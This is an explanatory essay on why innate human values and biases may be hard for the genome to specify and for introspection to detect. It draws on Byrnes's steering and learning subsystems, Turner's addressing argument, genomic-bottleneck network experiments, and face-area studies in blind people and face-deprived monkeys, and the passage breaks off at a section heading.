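# Why built-in human values and biases are hard for the genome to specify and for introspection to find

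## What is built into the brain, and what does it learn?

People are born with some likes and dislikes. Nobody has to teach a baby to dislike pain or to want food when hungry. These preferences come from brain circuits that the genome lays down, and they influence much of what an adult wants. But adults also want things that the genome can't have specified, such as a promotion or a particular kind of cake, and they worry about debt, which frightens only people who understand what it is. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long asked how the built-in part of the mind connects with the learned part. Some AI safety researchers also study this question because they face the similar problem of how to give a machine a goal that involves concepts it hasn't learned yet.

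A person's genes are in place long before that person learns what a sister or death is, and nothing in the genes marks which brain cells will come to represent either. So it seems that genes cannot build a circuit that reacts specifically to the thought of one's sister. People also seem unable to observe the rules that their innate circuits follow, even though they feel the output of those circuits when they are hungry, or afraid at the edge of a cliff. If both claims are right, the genome cannot specify most of what people value, and people cannot discover what it does specify just by looking inward.

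### Reward, prediction and the world model

Much of the vocabulary here comes from machine learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score, usually called the reward. The learner tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to do the same again. Reward in this sense is a training signal and need not be a prize or a pleasure. For a chess program, it can be the number 1 after a win.

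In the standard models, learning depends on how far the reward differs from what the learner expected:

prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

The learner then moves its prediction by some fraction of the error. Suppose a child expects the first slice of a new cake to be worth 2, it turns out to be worth 6, and the fraction is one half. The error is 4, so the prediction rises by 2, to 4. The error is 2 on the second slice and 1 on the third, as the prediction gets closer to 6.

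Brain cells that release the chemical dopamine behave much like this. According to the review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, they fire more when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond when it is as predicted, and fire less when it is worse. If the reward comes late, their firing dips at the usual time and jumps when the reward arrives. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, which draws largely on recordings from awake monkeys, adds that an animal does not learn from a cue and a reward occurring close together unless the reward is unexpected. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes how each good surprise raises the prediction, so that only a still better reward will set off the same burst again.

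The formula doesn't specify where the number for "reward received" comes from. A programmer chooses it for a chess program, but in an animal, some part of the brain has to work out that a taste is good or a fall is bad early in life, before the animal has learned much about either.

Predictive learning needs no such number. The learner guesses what it will see or hear next, then corrects its predictions using what it actually sees or hears. A child who drops a few cups comes to expect the crash. Over the years, this kind of learning finds patterns, and patterns among those patterns, and builds a world model, which is the learned set of concepts and predictions that a brain (or an AI system) uses to represent its surroundings. Learned concepts such as "grass", "debt" and "my sister" are each some pattern of activity in the world model. Predicting what will happen next does not by itself make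 any outcome desirable.

### A learner and what steers it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, combines these pieces into a picture of the whole brain in a series of posts about "brain-like AGI", last revised in January 2026. He means artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks on principles similar to the brain's. The third post, *Two Subsystems*, divides the brain into regions that have to learn before they are useful and regions that work from the start. The first group, the Learning Subsystem (or learning system), includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The second, the Steering Subsystem (or steering system), is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem.

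Byrnes calls the contents of the steering system "business logic", a software term that covers, for example, the unglamorous code that attaches a certain form to a tax return if the company is in California. In the body, one such rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to under-nourishment by producing a sensation of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Other rules specify which muscles to contract in order to vomit, or what to do when the senses indicate a precipice.

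Some innate circuits produce behaviour without learning. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to a circuit for running away. This makes sense because a mouse might not survive learning the response from experience. But the steering system gets its name from its job of sending training signals to the learning system. On Byrnes's account, the cortexes of squirrels and humans run roughly similar learning algorithms, and they learn different things largely because they receive different signals. In an example he calls oversimplified, the squirrel's brainstem might issue a reward for burying nuts and the human's for gaining status. Similarly, one learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on the reward and data it gets.

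The mouse also shows why a brain might need two separate visual systems. A bird overhead looks like an expanding dark blob, and a mouse's visual cortex may well learn that pattern. But the neurons that will store it are not determined in advance, so the genome cannot specify a connection from them to the escape circuit. The superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem, avoids this problem because its wiring does not depend on learning. Taste and smell have similar pairs of systems. The drawback is that the steering system works from fairly simple cues. It has no category for debt or soy sauce, so any theory that people have innate feelings about such things must explain how the information reached the innate circuits.

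Byrnes goes further in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, arguing that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. He draws an analogy with MuZero, a program that learns to play games by reinforcement. If its reward were permanently set to zero, it would make random moves forever and never come to pursue justice. This is a good reason to think that something must supply a reward, at least if the brain runs an algorithm of that general kind, but it doesn't show that the hypothalamus does so. Byrnes also cites more direct evidence that small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus coordinate parenting and sociability, as others do aggression. Extending this to a human sense of justice is an extrapolation, which Byrnes presents as something he expects.

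### How settled is this picture?

The two-system picture is one researcher's synthesis. An essay in the magazine Asterisk calls it "remarkable" but also "far from validated in its details". The essayist is sympathetic to the picture, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for the cortex. The essay cites, among other evidence, a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits in those regions. The finding is weaker evidence for the other half of the picture, that the cortex starts with nothing useful in it.

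Byrnes calls that other half "learning from scratch", the subject of the second post in his series. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more helpful to the animal than random ones, and become helpful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A memory system fits this definition, as does a new flash drive, because it has nothing useful to recall until something has been stored. Byrnes hypothesizes that the whole cortex is a memory system in this sense, though a very elaborate one, and that the striatum and cerebellum are too.

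Learning from scratch still requires innate structure, which distinguishes it from the "blank slate", the idea that the mind at birth has none. On this view, the cortex starts with random contents, but the genome specifies how it learns, how it turns what it has learned into output, how its regions connect, and how fast each of them changes. Learning from scratch also doesn't imply learning from culture or upbringing. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird tries out sounds until its brainstem recognizes a good song, and ends up with one that anyone would call innate, although it learned every note. Some changes in the brain hardly count as learning of this kind. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins, which is closer to keeping a tally than to building up knowledge.

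It is hard to tell how many neuroscientists agree with the hypothesis, because few of them pose the question in this form, and Byrnes says he is not sure himself. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, endorses a cortex that learns from scratch, and George Ellis and Mark Solms drew a similar boundary between "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" parts in a 2017 book. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis, since they hold that the mind contains many evolved modules. Byrnes is confident in it mostly because he has assumed it for years and found that he could still explain a wide range of facts. Outsiders can't easily check this, so the case for the hypothesis has to depend more on evidence from newborns and from anatomy.

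This account may remind some readers of the "triune brain", a mistaken model that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In his model, a reptilian core handles basic functions, a mammalian "limbic system" wrapped around it handles emotion, and a cortex on top does the thinking. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) explains that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, in different proportions, so evolution did not stack new structures on old ones. These regions also work together. An emotional response, for example, involves the cortex and the brainstem as well as the limbic structures. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* notes that neurobiologists discarded MacLean's model long ago, although introductory psychology textbooks still repeat it.

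Byrnes agrees that the triune theory is wrong and concedes that his own picture resembles it. The two differ most on evolution. He thinks the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both systems, so neither is the "old brain". He sees a counterpart in fruit flies, whose smell signals go both to a learning centre and to a separate innate one. The change since then has been in proportion, which fits the view of Steffen and colleagues. The telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of the brain in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. Byrnes also draws his dividing line in a different place from MacLean. He groups the amygdala, which popular accounts treat as the seat of primitive fear, with the cortex because he thinks both learn from scratch.

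The objection about independence is stronger. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* argues that cortical and subcortical regions work and evolve together so closely that one cannot assign thinking to either. Byrnes can accept much of this, since in his model the two systems constantly exchange signals. Both systems therefore take part in the desire for food and in the desire for a career, and it is a mistake to read him as assigning the first to the steering system and the second to the learning system.

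### Drives, values, goals and biases

Cake, an example Byrnes also uses, helps distinguish four things that people conflate in everyday speech. Suppose a woman ate a slice of almond cake at a wedding two years ago and has wanted another ever since.

Her **innate drive** is the circuit that makes sweet, energy-rich food rewarding, more so when she is hungry. It responds to signals from her tongue and gut and does not represent weddings or almonds. Her fondness for this cake is a **learned value**. The thought of it now attracts her, which it could not have done before the wedding. If she decides to order one for Saturday, that is an **explicit goal**, which she can put into words and plan for. Goals and values can conflict. For example, she might resolve to eat no cake until June and still find it just as tempting.

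On Saturday the cake turns out to be dry, and she finishes her slice anyway because it was expensive. This is a **bias**, a systematic lean in judgement or choice away from some standard. Here the standard is that money already spent should not affect what one does next, and psychologists call this bias the sunk cost fallacy. A bias is not a kind of wanting, since nobody sets out to honour sunk costs. Calling something a bias does not settle whether it has its own brain circuit or results from the way people learn in general.

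When Byrnes writes of innate drives related to altruism, he means whatever circuitry leads people to sometimes find helping others rewarding, not the dictionary concept of altruism. He sees no reason to expect one circuit for each English word, so a list of human values is a poor guide to what the genome contains.

### What a person can know about a feeling

Introspective access is knowledge of a mental state, or of its cause, gained without watching one's own behaviour or applying a general theory. It comes in degrees, as hunger illustrates.

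The woman with the cake can tell that she is hungry, and few people doubt that she has access to this feeling, at least in clear cases. If asked why she is hungry now, she may say that she skipped lunch. She may well be right, though the cause could also be the smell of a bakery she had just walked past, which she did not register. Even a correct answer would not show that she found the cause by introspection, because a colleague who saw her working through lunch would say the same thing, knowing that people who miss meals get hungry.

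A person also can't tell from feeling hungry what rule the hypothalamus follows, including which signals it combines, how it weighs them, and what else it does in response. On Byrnes's list, the state that makes a person hungry would also reduce fertility and dull the sense of pain if it lasted long enough. Neither effect can be inferred from the feeling of hunger, so people have to learn about them from physiology.

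The claim that people cannot read their innate circuits is about the rules those circuits follow. Most psychological experiments on self-knowledge instead test whether people know the causes of their behavior, such as why they picked one product over another. A person can know either without the other. Someone might know that hunger makes food more appealing but fail to notice that it decided a particular choice, or might name the right trigger every time without knowing how the circuit works.

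## Can the genome point to a learned concept?

Most people fear death, and the fear helps keep them alive. One might guess that evolution built it in, with a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with dread. In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), argued that the genome probably can't build such a circuit. He ran no experiment. His case is an argument about where concepts end up in the brain, and it can be set out in four steps:

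1. People learn the concept of death. It becomes a pattern of activity in the world model, which is probably in the cortex.
2. Nothing fixes in advance which cells will carry that pattern, and they differ from one person to the next.
3. A circuit laid down by the genome can respond to the pattern only if it connects to those cells. Building the connection takes an address that already holds before any learning.
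4. So the genome cannot build a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and stays silent otherwise.

The argument rules out only direct specification, such as a circuit of that kind, so genes can still influence whether people fear death. Turner compares the genome to a programmer who writes a training algorithm and chooses the data. The programmer helps produce everything the trained network does but can't predict which part of it will represent trees. People may also fear death without a dedicated circuit, because anyone who values anything can work out that dying would end it.

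The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In support of it, Turner notes that even the broad area that handles language varies between people, and that people born blind develop a very different layout of functional areas. His argument doesn't require the whole cortex to learn from scratch, although he thinks it likely does. Even a cortex with plenty of useful content at birth could lack a fixed location for a concept learned at age five.

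If the argument works, it applies to more than death. Turner infers that the genome also cannot build detectors for thoughts about one's family, seeking power or cheating on a partner, or for the belief that somebody else has higher status. People often want to punish a person who they think is scamming them, and on this view the urge needs some explanation other than a built-in scam detector. Turner applies the same reasoning to biases. A built-in sunk cost fallacy would need a circuit that detects sunk costs. A built-in framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, would need one that detects decisions involving probabilities. Turner also considers what happens when a concept changes. A child who learns that animals are made of cells still loves the dog, and he infers that no innate routine detects the change and transfers the love to the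 new concept.

He makes an exception for raw sensory input. Retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, are in a predictable place, so the genome could connect a simple cute-face detector to them and have it trigger a reward. Mice have an innate circuit of this type that makes them flee from an expanding dark blob. But a detector wired to the eyes responds only to visual input, so it would not respond when a father thinks about his baby on the train to work.

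### The same problem in machines

Turner came to the argument from a problem in AI. Suppose someone wants an AI system to value trees and plans to score it by its own estimate of how many trees exist. The system will learn some concept of a tree. But before training, nobody can write code that finds this concept among the network's internal numbers and reads off the estimate.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had called this kind of obstacle "inaccessible information" in 2020. In his example, a model predicts what Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what she says and correct the errors. The model may also represent what Alice is thinking, since this helps it predict her words. But the trainers have no record of her thoughts to compare the model's answers with, so they can't easily train it to report her thoughts.

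John Wentworth's "pointers problem", from the same year, concerns values. People care about things in their world models that they never observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy or only seems so. To give a machine that value, someone has to specify what in the machine's world model corresponds to the friend's happiness in the person's model.

Turner compared the genome to Christiano's trainers. The analogy is good but imperfect, because engineers can search a network for the concept after training, whereas the DNA sequence is complete before the brain has learned anything. Even genes that only become active at puberty have had the same sequence since conception.

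### A network of 1,000 units

A small artificial network illustrates the addressing problem. It has 1,000 hidden units between its inputs and outputs, each connected to every input and every output. The connections start at random strengths. At this stage the units are interchangeable, because swapping any two, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes.

Suppose that after training, one unit is active whenever the input concerns death. Which unit it is depends on the random starting strengths, and all 1,000 are equally likely. An engineer who must attach an alarm to one unit before training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one.

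Repeated tries don't help evolution much here, though Turner grants that it had a very large number of them. Imagine a million networks that all inherit an alarm attached to unit 412. In about 1,000 of them, the alarm will work by luck. Selecting those networks doesn't improve their descendants' odds, because the descendants inherit the same attachment but each network learns the concept in a new place.

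Networks often spread a concept over many units, which makes guessing even harder. If ten of the 1,000 units represent it, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten.

The odds are this bad because of two assumptions. The first is that the units are fully interchangeable. Brain cells are not, since cells that receive signals from the eyes will tend to learn about sights. If constraints like this confined the concept to a known group of 20 units, the chance would rise to 1 in 20. The second assumption is that the connection is fixed before training. One reader of Turner's essay proposed an alternative in which the genome encodes a few rough examples of trees and, once the brain has matured, some process finds the cells that respond to them most strongly, so no fixed address is needed. Turner didn't call this impossible, but he compared it to alignment proposals that sound plausible and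 then fail when tried. That is a judgement about likelihood, so it supports only a weaker version of the third premise, that a built-in circuit needs either a fixed address or a reliable way of finding one.

### Is the genome simply too small?

A different argument with a similar-sounding conclusion is that the genome doesn't hold enough information to describe the brain. According to Crosscombe and Sato's *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems* (2023), the human brain has about 86 billion neurons with around 7,000 synapses (connections) each, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Specifying where a synapse leads means picking out one neuron among 86 billion, which takes log₂(86 × 10⁹) ≈ 36 bits. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each carries 2 bits because there are four possibilities.

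wiring: 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶ bits

genome: 3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

A full wiring diagram would therefore need a genome more than three million times as long, though the exact factor depends on the inputs. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counted 10¹⁴ synapses at 37 bits each, which makes the genome about 600,000 times too small. *Lost in translation* considers a very conservative estimate of one bit per synapse, which still leaves the genome more than 16,000 times too small. The genome would fall short even if all of it were devoted to the brain.

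This shows that the genome can't list all the brain's connections one by one, but it might still be able to specify particular ones. In the network of 1,000 units, naming a unit takes only about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But whichever 10 bits the engineer writes down before training will be wrong in 999 networks out of 1,000.

The same goes for the brain. Suppose a detector for thoughts of death has to receive signals from 1,000 particular neurons. Identifying them all would take 36,000 bits, or 0.0006% of the genome, and a hundred such detectors would take 0.06%. DNA doesn't identify neurons by number, and most of it isn't free for this purpose, but these estimates are small enough to leave a lot of room for error. A small genome could specify detectors for death, family and status if the relevant neurons were in the same places in everyone's brain.

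A longer genome would not help with the addressing problem, though. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, but the extra length gives it no way to refer to what an individual lungfish will learn. The worm *C. elegans* has neither problem. A table of every possible connection between its 302 neurons would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds some 200 million (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The wiring is also largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, so the same addresses work in each animal.

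### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador called the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck", but he still thinks most animal behaviour is innate. For example, some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concluded that since the genome has no room for a wiring diagram, it must contain rules for wiring. A very short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can cover a network of any size.

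Shuvaev and colleagues, a group that includes Zador, tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They used two artificial networks, a large one that performs a task and a small one that represents the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates all the large network's connections. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they measured how well a newly built large network performed before any training of its own.

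| Task | Compression | Performance before training | Performance of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider (a video game) | about 3,500-fold | nearly at the trained level | reached after several hundred games |
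| HalfCheetah (a simulated running animal) | 4.9-fold | nearly at the trained level | reached after several thousand attempts |

Guessing would score 10% on the first three rows. In the 322-fold case, a "genome" of 1,973 numbers produced a network with 636,010. Shuffling the strengths among the connections left the untrained network no better than guessing, so the positions of the connections mattered as well as their strengths.

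These results show that a small genome can build more than crude machinery. They don't refute Turner's argument, because all the addresses in the experiment are fixed. A pixel in the top left corner has the same label in every generation, and the researchers decided beforehand which output unit stands for "seven". The small network builds a seven-detector out of pixels, much as Turner's exception would allow, and never has to find a concept of seven that another network has learned.

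Another result fits his exception, although the researchers weren't testing it. They passed on some layers of a compressed network that had learned to classify photographs to a network that had to learn to recognize house numbers. Inheriting the first two layers, which are closest to the sensory input (the pixels), made learning faster than starting from random connections, but inheriting the last two, which are closest to the categories, made it slower.

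There are reasons to be cautious about the compression figures. The networks are tiny next to a brain, and engineers already knew that they could often delete 90% of a network's connections with little loss in performance. The training cycle also copies what each generation has learned back into its "genome". Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that real inheritance doesn't work this way, though they think the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. The experiment shows that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but it's weaker evidence that natural selection would find them.

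A follow-up paper, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the kind of wiring a small genome produces. Its network is a chain of identical modules that has to remember a stream of ones and zeros. In one task, it must output whether the last few digits contain an odd or even number of ones. A small generator network sets only the links from each module to the next. For comparison, the researchers also trained those links directly.

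Both methods solved the tasks, but the generated links were far more regular. Rebuilding the links between the first 30 modules with 90% accuracy required adding together between 2 and 6 basic patterns for the generated links, and more than 25 for the directly trained ones. The generated links were also strongly correlated from one module to the next (0.67 to 0.90), while the trained ones hardly were (0.05 to 0.14). A compact rule tends to produce repeated patterns, which suits a structure with many similar parts. It would suit a detector for one person's concept of death much less well, because those connections would depend on how that person happened to learn the concept. In this design, each network learns the connections that turn its modules' activity into an answer, rather than having them generated.

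### Three possibilities and a changing estimate

Turner sums up the situation as a choice between three possibilities, of which at least one must be true:

1. AI researchers can solve the problem of inaccessible information, and the genome has already solved it.
2. The genome solves it in some way that AI researchers can't copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting thoughts and concepts.

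The list is complete because the genome either reaches a good share of these concepts or doesn't, and if it does, people either can or can't borrow the method. Turner argues for the third possibility, that the genome doesn't reach the "vast majority" of them, and thinks that either the first or the third would be very important for AI alignment. That wording leaves some room for overlap between the possibilities. The reader who suggested finding the tree concept by example expected the genome to reach only a few concepts, by a method that might not work for very powerful AI systems, and counted this as the second possibility. Turner asked whether it was really the third with a few exceptions. Their disagreement on this point was more about how to classify that view than about the brain.

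He also estimated probabilities, which he later revised. He first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for checking whether one is thinking about other people. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the chance that the genome accesses "several interesting mental events" at about 8%. He lowered this to 3% in August 2022, partly because of criticisms from the 1950s of calling behaviour innate, and raised it to 30% in October 2024.

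The last change is by far the largest, and it concerns the second premise. It followed the discovery of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks that confines what the network learns from chosen examples to a chosen part of it. An engineer who uses it can decide roughly where a concept will form and attach something there in advance. In the network of 1,000 units, this would be like ensuring that everything about death ends up among units 1 to 20. Turner says it seems possible that the genome does this with the cortex, but it isn't clear that it can or does. He therefore changed his estimate because of a finding about artificial networks, without new evidence about brains. He now gives the argument much less than the 97% he gave it in 2022.

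The brain does have coarse addresses. Scientific Frontline's *A Gene-Encoded Blueprint Tells Growing Neurons Which Brain Regions to Connect With* (2026) describes a mouse brain study by Koike and colleagues. The activity of many genes rises and falls gradually across the brain, and the researchers combined these gradients into one set of maps for regions that send nerve fibres and another for regions that receive them. Matching values on the two maps predict which regions connect. PsyPost's *new computational tool decodes the molecular rules of brain connectivity* reports that a wiring map simulated from the gradients closely matched the real one.

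So the genome can probably direct a nerve fibre to a region, even in a brain with far too many connections for it to list. But a region holds many cells, and those that will carry a given concept may be as interchangeable as the units in the example. The genome can point to a concept by pointing to a region only if learning reliably puts that concept, and little else, there.

### What does "directly" mean?

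Some critics thought Turner's central term was too vague to support his conclusion. Ngo objected that words such as "inaccessible" and "intractable" were too strong for such a complex topic. He wrote that one person might call a method roundabout while another might call it direct specification. He couldn't easily tell whether he disagreed with Turner's view or only with the presentation. Turner pointed to his definition, a circuit that fires when the person has the thought and not otherwise, and conceded that it might leave some room for doubt. He had considered saying in his title that values and biases only "seem" inaccessible. He kept the stronger wording because he believed it, but accepted that it could present an inference as a fact.

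Another reader's example shows why people might misunderstand each other on this question. Suppose the genome builds a face detector that stores whichever face a baby sees most often and then rewards the child for seeing it. In most families the circuit would store a parent's face, so one could fairly say that the genome has arranged for children to love their parents. Turner agreed that the genome could do this, but thought the circuit probably wouldn't be locating the concept "family" in the world model. His definition supports this view, since the detector wouldn't fire when the child thought about her mother with her eyes shut.

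The definition is also very strict. Read literally, "when and only when" excludes the mouse's escape circuit as a bird detector, because the circuit responds to any expanding dark blob. A circuit that tracked thoughts of death four times out of five would also fail, even though it would matter a great deal to the person who had it. Turner's argument is most convincing against precise detectors. It is less convincing against rough ones, where Ngo's complaint has some force.

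Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to a compressed model from which development generates a new animal, with many genes jointly influencing each trait. They reject the comparison to a blueprint, in which each part of the drawing matches a part of the building. On this account, the genome specifies even the simplest reflex indirectly, so "direct" in Turner's distinction can't mean that some stretch of DNA corresponds to the finished circuit. The distinction has to rest on whether the circuit takes its input from a learned concept.

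Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued that if human brains reliably converge on some algorithm, then the genome effectively specifies that algorithm. Turner replied that he would call this indirect specification. The visual cortex reliably develops cells that detect edges, and artificial networks that learn to see develop edge detectors too, but in his view nobody has specified the detectors directly in either case. He said he wished he had been more explicit about the term. Kosoy answered that the term was ill-defined, because with a suitable choice of code anything can be said to specify anything else.

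She offered a replacement from information theory. Treat the brain as a function of a genome *g* and an environment *e*, and let *h*(*g*, *e*) be some property of the brain, such as a value or a bias. One can then ask how much mutual information *h* has with *g* and how much it has with *e*. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

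I(*g*; *h*) = H(*h*) − H(*h* | *g*)

H(*h*) is the initial uncertainty about the property, and H(*h* | *g*) is the uncertainty that remains once the genome is known. Suppose an orphanage randomly places half its children in Finnish-speaking homes and half in Korean-speaking ones. There is one bit of uncertainty about which language a child will speak. Knowing the home removes that uncertainty and knowing the genome doesn't reduce it, so the environment provides one bit and the genome none. Kosoy also suggested asking whether it is harder to change the property by altering the genome or by altering the environment.

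These questions are clear, but they differ from Turner's. If every human comes to fear death, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the mutual information is zero for both genes and environment, whether or not a death circuit exists. Getting another answer would require including genomes unlike any human's and deciding how likely each one is. Mutual information can also be high where there is no detector. For example, a gene that made sugar taste more intense would probably make people fonder of almond cake, although no innate circuit has almond cake as its input.

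Another reader proposed looking for isolated effects. If a gene changed how its carriers think about seeking power but changed nothing else observable without a brain scan, the genome would have fine control over that concept, however indirect the mechanism. This comes closer to what Turner had in mind, because a gene that acts on a general process such as taste or attention would probably change many things at once. The reader expected the hard part to be verifying that an effect was isolated. Turner's side replied that they already accepted that genes influence such things, and wanted to know by what mechanism.

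## Do learned concepts form in predictable places in the brain?

If every concept formed in the same place in everyone's brain, the genome could specify a connection to that place, and Turner's argument would fail. He considered a version of this possibility, in which the cortex might nearly always learn edges in one area and shapes in another, then form the concept of a person at a reliable position relative to those two. An innate circuit could then monitor that position.

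Turner's counterexample was people born blind. Their brains are laid out differently, so he inferred that their concept of a person forms somewhere else, where a circuit monitoring the usual location would miss it. Yet blind people care about others. He concluded that such a circuit probably doesn't exist, and that if it did, it could not be an important reason why they care.

This doesn't quite follow, because evolution can preserve a circuit that works in most people, and people might come to care about others in several ways. The circuit could therefore matter for sighted people even if blind people do without it. The argument also assumes that blind people's concepts form in different places, which neuroscientists can check.

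### Faces learned by touch

Sighted people have a patch on the underside of the brain, the fusiform face area, that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, looked for it in 15 people blind from birth. The participants felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes while an fMRI scanner measured their brain activity. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* reports that 15 sighted people did the same. According to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, touching a face activated the same location about equally strongly in both groups.

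Experiments with sound support the same conclusion. In *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017), 14 people born blind listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Activity in the part of the cortex that contains the face area differed between the four categories. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained blind adults to recognize faces that a device had converted into sound. The region around the face area then responded more strongly to those faces than to other converted images. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, got a similar result on the left side of the brain.

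At least for faces, then, blindness doesn't change the location. These results don't show that people are born knowing what a face is, because blind people have felt their own faces and those of their relatives. But something must lead the brain to process faces in that spot. The results count against two hypotheses. One is that the patch specializes in faces because it receives input from the centre of gaze, and people usually look directly at faces. This can't explain the result in people who have never had such input. The other is that the patch prefers curved shapes, but in the blind participants it responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes.

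A third hypothesis, that connections with other regions determine the location, did better. Murty's team measured how activity in the patch rises and falls with activity elsewhere in the brain, and trained a computer model to predict from this where the face response would appear. A model trained on sighted people made accurate predictions for blind people, and vice versa. The genome can direct nerve fibres to particular regions, so it could plausibly set the location of the face response this way. But the measurements come from adults, so they can't show that the connections formed before the response to faces.

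Other areas vary more from person to person. Georgetown University's *A Brain Fingerprint* (2024) reports that in people born blind, the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, develops a pattern of connections unique to each person. This supports Turner's description of blind people's brains, but not his inference about where their concepts form. The location of language processing, his other example, also varies among sighted people. Most people process language mainly in the left half of the brain, but a minority do so in the right, so an inherited connection to the left half would miss their main language areas.

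### Monkeys that had never seen a face

In a 2017 study, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues raised macaque monkeys without letting them see faces, which nobody can do with children. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) explain in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that the carers wore masks from the day the monkeys were born but left their hands and bodies visible. Room dividers hid the other monkeys in the colony, although the young ones could still hear and smell them.

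After a year without seeing faces, the monkeys had no face patches on brain scans. Patches for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places, so their visual development was not generally impaired. When given a free choice, they looked mostly at hands, while ordinary monkeys looked at faces. Their responses to faces never became as strong as those of ordinary monkeys, even after they began seeing faces.

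Face patches take time to appear, even when monkeys see plenty of faces. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* followed four infant monkeys who lived with their mothers and other monkeys, and scanned two of them intensively from the age of 10 days to more than two years. Arcaro and Livingstone put the earliest clear preference for still pictures of faces at around 200 days.

A face patch may need some experience of faces, through any sense, and form in a place the genome influences. That would be compatible with both the monkey results and the seemingly conflicting results from blind people, whose face area developed without sight. The blind participants knew faces by touch, and the researchers tested them by touch, whereas the monkeys saw pictures of faces, which they had never seen before.

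In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network to classify photographs after removing every image that contained a face. Some of its units still came to prefer faces, though less specifically than in a normally trained network. Apparently, features learned from other objects can produce some preference for faces. This complicates the monkey result, because the monkeys also had other objects to learn from. Either their brains learn differently from this network or the scans missed a weaker preference.

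The strongest evidence that a regular location doesn't require innate content comes from things evolution couldn't have prepared the brain to recognize. Arcaro and Livingstone report that young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart developed patches that respond to those symbols, in much the same places in each monkey. People who can read have a patch for text in a regular location, and illiterate people don't. Children who played a lot of Pokémon developed areas that respond to its characters.

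Arcaro and Livingstone explain this with maps that are present at birth. Neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in the visual cortex, and this arrangement repeats from one visual area to the next. The parts of the map that represent the centre of vision respond best to small, curved shapes, while the parts that represent the edges respond best to large, straight ones. Faces have many curves and tend to be in the centre of vision, so learning strengthens the response to faces there. Buildings and landscapes fill the edges of vision, so learning strengthens the response to them in the parts that represent the edges. The maps influence where the brain represents each category without containing any information about faces or buildings.

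This explanation does not easily account for the blind participants, whose face area showed no preference for curves. Arcaro and Livingstone note that the maps persist in people born blind, so their layout might still help determine the face area's location. The two groups of researchers disagree about how much the location depends on the maps and how much it depends on connections to distant regions. On either account, the genome can make a region's position predictable without specifying what the region will learn.

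### What two-month-olds can already distinguish

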